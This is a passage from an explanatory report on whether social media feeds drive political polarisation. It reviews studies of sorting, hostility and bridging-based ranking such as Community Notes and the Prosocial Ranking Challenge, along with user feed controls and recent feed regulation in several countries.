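Discussion groups can also separate because members who feel outnumbered leave. In *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025), Törnberg simulated 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, and placed them at random in 20 groups. At each step, one person had ten conversations within their group and moved to another group if too few were with people who shared their opinion.

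In an evenly mixed group, the chance that a person finds no agreement in the ten conversations is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of finding it at most once is 11 in 1,024. If people left only when they found no agreement, the groups stayed mixed. If they also left when they found it just once, the groups separated almost completely. When someone in a group's minority leaves, the remaining members of that minority are more outnumbered, so more of them leave.

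The title overstates the result, since people in the model have a preference, though a very weak one. The groups are also tiny, averaging five members, so chance can easily leave someone outnumbered. A forum with thousands of members should be harder to tip.

Törnberg concludes that if a forum's software showed members of the minority more posts they agreed with, fewer of them might leave. Personalisation would then narrow what each person saw but keep the group mixed. Törnberg doesn't expect groups on X or Facebook to tip towards one side as members leave, because unfollowing someone there doesn't make other people's feeds less agreeable to them.

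### What long-run trends allow

A 2021 *Nature* study of Reddit found little sign that using the site had gradually made people more partisan. Isaac Waller and Ashton Anderson analysed 5.1 billion comments in 10,000 communities over 14 years. They placed the communities on a political scale based on the users they shared, then followed where people commented. Political activity on Reddit became much more polarised around the 2016 presidential election, but individual users seldom did. New users caused a disproportionate share of the change, and all of the increase that year came from right-wing activity.

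This fits badly with the idea that years of narrow exposure or online quarrels pushed users apart. The timing points to events outside the platform. However, Waller and Anderson measured where people commented, and someone can come to despise the other party without changing forums.

Age trends also suggest that the internet is not the main cause of polarisation. In a 2017 study, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people used the internet and social media much less. One possible reason is that older Americans spend more time watching partisan cable news.

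The same three economists later compared trends in affective polarisation across rich countries over four decades. Polarisation rose most in the United States and fell in about half of the countries, including Germany and Sweden, although the internet spread through all of them. American polarisation began to grow faster in the mid-1990s, when Fox News and MSNBC launched. Countries where polarisation fell tended to spend more on public broadcasting, but a comparison of so few countries can't show that this was the cause.

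Online contact could still have contributed in the United States, since people who never go online may pick up the same set of opinions from television hosts who do. A country's political system may also determine whether sorting turns into dislike. Vedam and colleagues cite research in which supporters of governing parties felt warmer towards their coalition partners than agreement on policy could explain. The United States has only two main parties and little experience of coalitions.

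The rise in polarisation may not be entirely harmful. Törnberg told Hendrix that American politics in the 1950s and 1960s was calmer partly because it excluded many issues, including questions about the rights of groups of people. Polarisation rises when parties take opposing positions on such issues, but the people affected may be better off than when neither party would discuss those issues.

### Where the two accounts part ways

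The filter-bubble account and the account based on hostility and sorting predict different results from several changes to a feed.

| Change | If isolation divides people | If hostility and sorting divide them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer posts from one's own side | Polarisation falls | Little change unless the posts were hostile | No measurable change on Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) |
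| Fewer hostile posts from either side | Little change | Dislike falls | Warmth rose by about two points on X (Piccardi and colleagues) |
| More posts from the other side | Polarisation falls | The result depends on their tone | Opposing news reduced dislike slightly (Levy); posts by opposing political figures and groups made Republicans more conservative (Bail and colleagues) |
| Ranking by engagement | Posts fit the user's values better | Posts provoke the user more | Posts that conflicted with users' values gained most on X (Epstein and colleagues) |

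Experiments so far provide more evidence that hostility causes dislike than that isolation does, at least over a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about sorting, because none of the four in the table tested whether people's tastes and opinions had become more closely aligned with their party.

Törnberg's model predicts that as online contact grows, Republicans in Mississippi and Ohio will become more alike, even in food, music and sport, while neighbours who vote differently will have less in common. The change should appear first in places that went online early. A filter bubble could push the two parties apart on gun control or abortion, but there is no particular reason it would lead people who vote the same way in distant states to start liking the same music.

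## Changing the feed: bridging, diversity and user control

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with a feed. If it is too uniform, software can add variety. If it is too hostile, software can favour posts that people on both sides approve of. If the problem is that companies decide what everyone sees, users or lawmakers can take over some of those decisions.

### Adding variety to a list

A recommender that scores every post separately can fill a feed with near-copies. Someone who likes one video about sourdough will probably like nine more, so all ten get high scores. Diversity re-ranking chooses posts one at a time and penalises those that resemble what it has already chosen. The computer scientists Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published the best-known version in 1998. In a simple form, each remaining post gets this score:

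score = relevance − w × similarity to the most similar post already chosen

The number w sets the weight given to variety. Suppose w is 0.5, and relevance and similarity both range from 0 to 1. The algorithm ranks the most relevant of three videos first, then chooses between the other two for second place.

| Video | Relevance | Similarity to the first video | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
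| Sourdough lesson | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| Another sourdough lesson | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 |
| Report on a bakers' strike | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |

The strike report moves up to second place, although the user is less likely to want it. If w were below about 0.36, the second lesson would keep its place.

The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. A conservative's posts about tax, schools and crime look varied if it compares subjects, as do a liberal's and a conservative's bread recipes if it compares political sides. The language models that Ghasemian and colleagues tested narrowed the range of political views until they were told to broaden it.

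Older research suggests that people want some variety but not too much. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2005 study in which people valued recommendations more as variety increased, up to a point, and then less. It also describes a 2010 experiment in which Munson and Resnick gave people political articles they would agree or disagree with. Lists of articles they disagreed with left people dissatisfied. Mostly agreeable lists made some people happier but not others, so Munson and Resnick distinguished "challenge-averse" readers from "diversity-seeking" ones, and no single value of w will suit both groups.

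Re-ranking for diversity also ignores tone, so an insult from the other side counts as much toward diversity as a thoughtful argument. Bail and colleagues' experiment suggests that seeing posts from opposing politicians for a month can harden people's opinions.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them as helpful or not. If X displayed the notes that the most users rated helpful, the larger or more active political side would decide which ones appeared.

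Instead, the software fits the matrix factorisation formula to the ratings, with notes in place of videos:

predicted rating = mean + rater's term + note's term + rater's vector · note's vector

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The software receives no information about which raters are on the left or right, but political disagreement explains much of the pattern in the ratings, so the vectors come to represent it. The note's term measures the approval left after accounting for whether the note suits the rater's side. In an early version that X made public, a note generally needed a term of at least 0.40 to appear.

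Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 from people on the left, whose vector is −1, and 20 from people on the right, whose vector is 1. The mean is 0.3, and each rater's own term is 0.

| | Note about a doctored photo | Note about a senator's motives |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
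| Total helpful ratings | 80 | 80 |
| Note's vector | 0 | −0.375 |
| Note's term | 0.50 | 0.275 |

The notes have equal votes, but only the one about the photo would appear. The formula effectively gives each side the same weight, however many of its members voted. For the note about the senator, the midpoint between 95% and 20% is 57.5%, or 0.575, and subtracting the mean of 0.3 leaves 0.275.

The example leaves out the penalty that keeps the fitted numbers small. In X's early version, this penalty was five times as heavy for a note's term as for its vector. The difference matters when only people on the left have rated a note, because their approval could mean that the note is good or merely that it suits the left. The software attributes most of the approval to politics until people on the right have rated the note too, because a large vector is penalized less than a large term.

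Approval from both sides does not guarantee that a note is accurate, since both may find a false note convincing. A correct note may also never appear if one side is strongly attached to the claim it corrects. The vectors capture only the main divisions among raters, so a note that Democrats and Republicans both like could still be unfair to a small religious group.

### Five rankers on three platforms

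Bridging is harder to apply to a whole feed than to Community Notes, which only has to select corrections and has votes on them. Most posts in a feed have no such ratings. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far. They held a competition for ranking methods that might reduce polarisation or otherwise benefit society, and chose three with help from expert judges. They added two of their own, based on software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped to pay for testing those two.

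The experiment covered 9,386 American adults on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the text of the first few dozen posts in their feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared on screen. For comparison, the server left the feeds of about two in seven participants unchanged. It waited half a second before returning anyone's feed, so differences in loading speed could not affect the results.

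| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal organisation taking a typically conservative view | Not significant |
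| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both average Republicans and average Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

The researchers had planned to combine the five groups in their main analysis. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index of how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends in it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

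Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X, where only Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent. The researchers don't know why X differed. The rise is good evidence that a company can change an engagement-based feed without losing users' attention, though companies usually assume otherwise.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content they considered bad for the world. The index of these experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and news can be depressing.

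Most other outcomes did not measurably change, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of recent news did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. However, general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the results for individual rankers are less informative than the combined result because the experiment was too small to show that any ranker was better than another. Diverse Approval came closest to the principle behind Community Notes, but it used a language model's predictions of what each party would like instead of real votes, so its weak result is not much evidence against the method X uses. Moving hostile posts down seemed to help, which would fit Piccardi and colleagues' finding on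 X.

### How much a small effect is worth

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in warmth has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so narrowing it by 1.5 points reverses about two and a half years of growth. But Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that polarisation has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year, and at that rate the 0.027 fall in the whole index would reverse only about 15 months of growth. Both comparisons depend on how slowly polarisation has grown.

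Other methods have produced larger effects. A recent review found that attempts to reduce partisan dislike, most of them one-off exercises, narrowed the gap in warmth by an average of 5.4 points. But the effects of a single exercise tend to fade, and somebody has to persuade people to take part. A platform, by contrast, could change its ranking for every user and leave the change in place.

Sample size alone does not explain the contrast with the 2020 Facebook experiments. Nyhan and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation after reducing like-minded posts, though they could have detected one as small as about 0.019 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the earlier experiments changed the wrong thing. They altered how much people saw from each side, whereas several of the new rankers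 selected posts that might bring the sides together.

Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes, and three showed significant effects. Ten tests at the 5% level would produce half a false positive on average, so chance probably can't explain all three. It could still explain any one of them. The polarisation result passed the 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold, which the results for experience and time on X did pass.

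Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025, although the researchers had planned for up to about 12,000. They found no sign that people left some groups more than others, or that those who left differed from those who stayed. This makes it less likely that dropout produced the effect, but it can't show how the feeds would affect people who remove a browser extension within a few days.

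The last survey also came before six months had passed. The rankers started between early September and late October, so most participants had used their altered feeds for roughly three to four and a half months when they answered. That is still much longer than Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment.

The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so participants could have done much of their scrolling on unaltered feeds. A platform that changed its ranking on every device might therefore have a larger effect. The effect might also be different for people who use only phones, whom the study left out.

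A platform-wide change would also affect what people post. If creators learn from ranking which posts spread, as Clementson argues, a bridging feed should encourage politicians and journalists to write for both sides. Stray and colleagues expect this to add to the benefit. But creators could learn to imitate whatever the software promotes, for example by professing respect for the other side before attacking it.

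### The feed that people prefer

A smaller experiment suggests why companies may hesitate. Jason Burton and colleagues presented it at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, and the University of Copenhagen summarises it in *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Five hundred Americans, half of them liberals and half conservatives, first voted on 72 short posts arguing for positions on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs about the same topics, read a feed of three posts, and stated their beliefs again.

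The researchers compared five ways of choosing the three posts:

- at random
- by the total number of votes, whether for or against
- by approval from the reader's own political side (personalised engagement ranking)
- by approval from both sides (bridging)
- by how much the posts were likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

Of the five ranking methods, personalised engagement ranking produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated its posts as more insightful. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The ranking designed for accuracy produced more accurate judgements than random or engagement-based ranking, which supports the idea that agreement and accuracy need different methods.

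If the finding generalises, asking users how much they learned from a feed is a poor way to judge the feed. But the feeds in the experiment had only three posts, and the researchers measured beliefs straight afterwards. The personalised ranking also showed people what their own side liked. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm tends to promote posts that conflict with users' values, so this part of the experiment is closer to the filter bubble that Pariser feared than to X's feed.

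### Giving users the controls

If people want different amounts of variety, a platform could let each of them choose. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the imitation of YouTube, tested this with a news recommender in late 2021. They recruited 102 Americans who had voted in 2020. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half could also open a page that showed what the software had inferred about them. The page had two sliders for each of 11 topics, one for how much they wanted to read about it and one for the political slant of the articles.

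The researchers measured how extreme a feed was by scoring articles from 0 for centrist to 2 for very liberal or very conservative. The table divides users into thirds by how extreme their initial recommendations were.

| Starting recommendations | Change with sliders | Change without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | Little change |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | Little change |

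People with sliders seemed to steer towards a moderate amount of partisanship, which Liu and colleagues call a possible "sweet spot". The page also made people more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were.

However, political diversity fell in both groups. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at once. If someone starts with five very liberal and five very conservative articles and ends with ten centrist ones, the new feed has no extreme articles but only one point of view. Sliders can therefore help someone move away from a partisan feed without giving them a wider range of opinion.

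The experiment was small, with about 17 people in each cell of the table. None of the differences between people with and without sliders would remain significant after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers suggest. The researchers also paid participants to spend an hour thinking about news, whereas many users never open a settings page.

Large platforms have begun to offer similar controls. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram users have been able to adjust the topics in their main feed since June. Like the slider for interest, this control lets users ask for more politics, but it has no equivalent of the slider for political slant.

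Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets users pick from feeds that other people have built. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now working on GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create feeds like those the team tested. The project will show whether anyone wants such a feed, although the people who choose one may be the ones who need it least.

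Polls suggest that many people would rather have no ranking at all. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) strongly links the preference for chronological order to age, and suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. It is just as plausible that people become heavy users because they like what the algorithm shows them.

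People don't always use the feed they say they prefer. Only about a quarter of the active X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited had been using the chronological feed. The two samples are not comparable, but the gap is a reason to think default settings matter.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to infer things such as someone's interests. The alternative does not have to be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos popular in the user's country and around the world. Such a feed gives people more in common but may narrow the range of what everyone watches.

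A feed option is of little use if it is hard to find or the app keeps resetting it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom gives its side of a case about this in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). It sued Meta in 2025 and won. The court ordered Meta to let users switch feeds easily from where they read them and to keep their choice after they close the app. An appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the penalty for ignoring it. Two months after many users received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. By August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying, but it had taken the case to the Netherlands' highest court.

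The European Commission has focused on harm and compulsive use rather than political narrowing. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram broke the law through features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, according to Stanciuc's *EU* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among the faults. In November the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed because a "rabbit hole effect" could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

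European court rulings may also give platforms a reason to let users control their feeds. Websites that host users' posts are normally not liable for all of them. In *The Algorithm, Singular* (2026), Hof explains that a service can lose this protection under a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads. A German court has since named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of networks that could keep it. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (2026), Hof argues that the German court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds, but welcomes its reasoning about user control.

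After Australia consulted on feed choice, its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, which will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, Smalley reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that, after a 12-month transition, users could make posts from followed accounts the first thing they see every time they sign in. The group Teach Us Consent had campaigned for recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. It now wants the same in the United Kingdom, where the government has pointed instead to its planned ban on social media for under-16s, Channel 4 News reported in *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026).

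China directly regulates how narrow feeds can be. Since March 2022, its rules have required platforms to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against "information cocoons", a term that Sunstein had used in a 2006 book. The regulator told platforms to stop pushing large amounts of very similar content to users. But the 2022 rules also require recommenders to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", so a more varied feed in China won't necessarily include more criticism of the government.

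American states have mostly regulated feeds for children. Under New York's final rules, platforms will need a parent's consent to give under-18s feeds based on their past likes and other engagement (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). The rules start on 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

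California has a similar law, which Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged as a violation of free speech. On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block its main provisions while the case continues. He wrote that a personalised feed "is merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). In his view, a platform expresses a value when it decides to ban posts about self-harm, but not when it predicts that someone will watch cat videos.

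The mirror is a misleading description of how feeds affect people. Yu and colleagues showed that changing YouTube's recommendations changed what people watched, and X's algorithm led users to follow new accounts. But a feed can influence people without expressing an opinion, and the judge had to decide only whether it expressed one. A company that promotes compassionate posts is making a value judgement, so an American law that required this kind of bridging might be harder to defend than one that restricts ranking by engagement.

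These laws are unlikely to reduce political hostility quickly by offering a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes after people used one for three months, and the experiment on X suggests that people keep following accounts an algorithm led them to. A better reason for such laws is that people should be able to decide how software selects what they read, whether or not their politics change.

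### Who decides what counts as bridging

Critics can object that somebody has to define diversity and bridging. For Diverse Approval, one team in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the language model GPT-4o-mini to estimate how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post qualified if both estimates were at least 3. The team did not systematically check the estimates. For Challenging Stereotypes, another team filtered out strongly partisan, conspiratorial and very pessimistic posts, using cut-offs it chose by hand. The organisers also dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance after finding that it mostly detected long comments.

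A bridging feed can favour what established groups already agree on. In the American South of 1955, a post calling for integrated schools would have won little approval from white segregationists, so a bridging feed might have ranked it below uncontroversial posts, even though the demand was right. The choice of groups matters too. A feed that bridges Republicans and Democrats may do nothing for tenants and landlords, or for people whom both parties ignore.

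Supporters can reply that every feed involves such decisions. Someone at X chose to make a reply count ten times as much as a like, and a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. Stray and colleagues add that they want to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or make everyone agree. So they measured whether people disliked each other less rather than whether their opinions converged.

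This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ranking by engagement is neutral, but it leaves open who should choose the alternative. Community Notes avoids part of this problem because the dividing lines come from users' ratings rather than from the company. Bluesky lets users choose among feeds, so several definitions can compete. But people who enjoy political fights are unlikely to pick a feed designed to calm them down. To reach them, a platform would have to make bridging the default, and the company would again be deciding what most people see.
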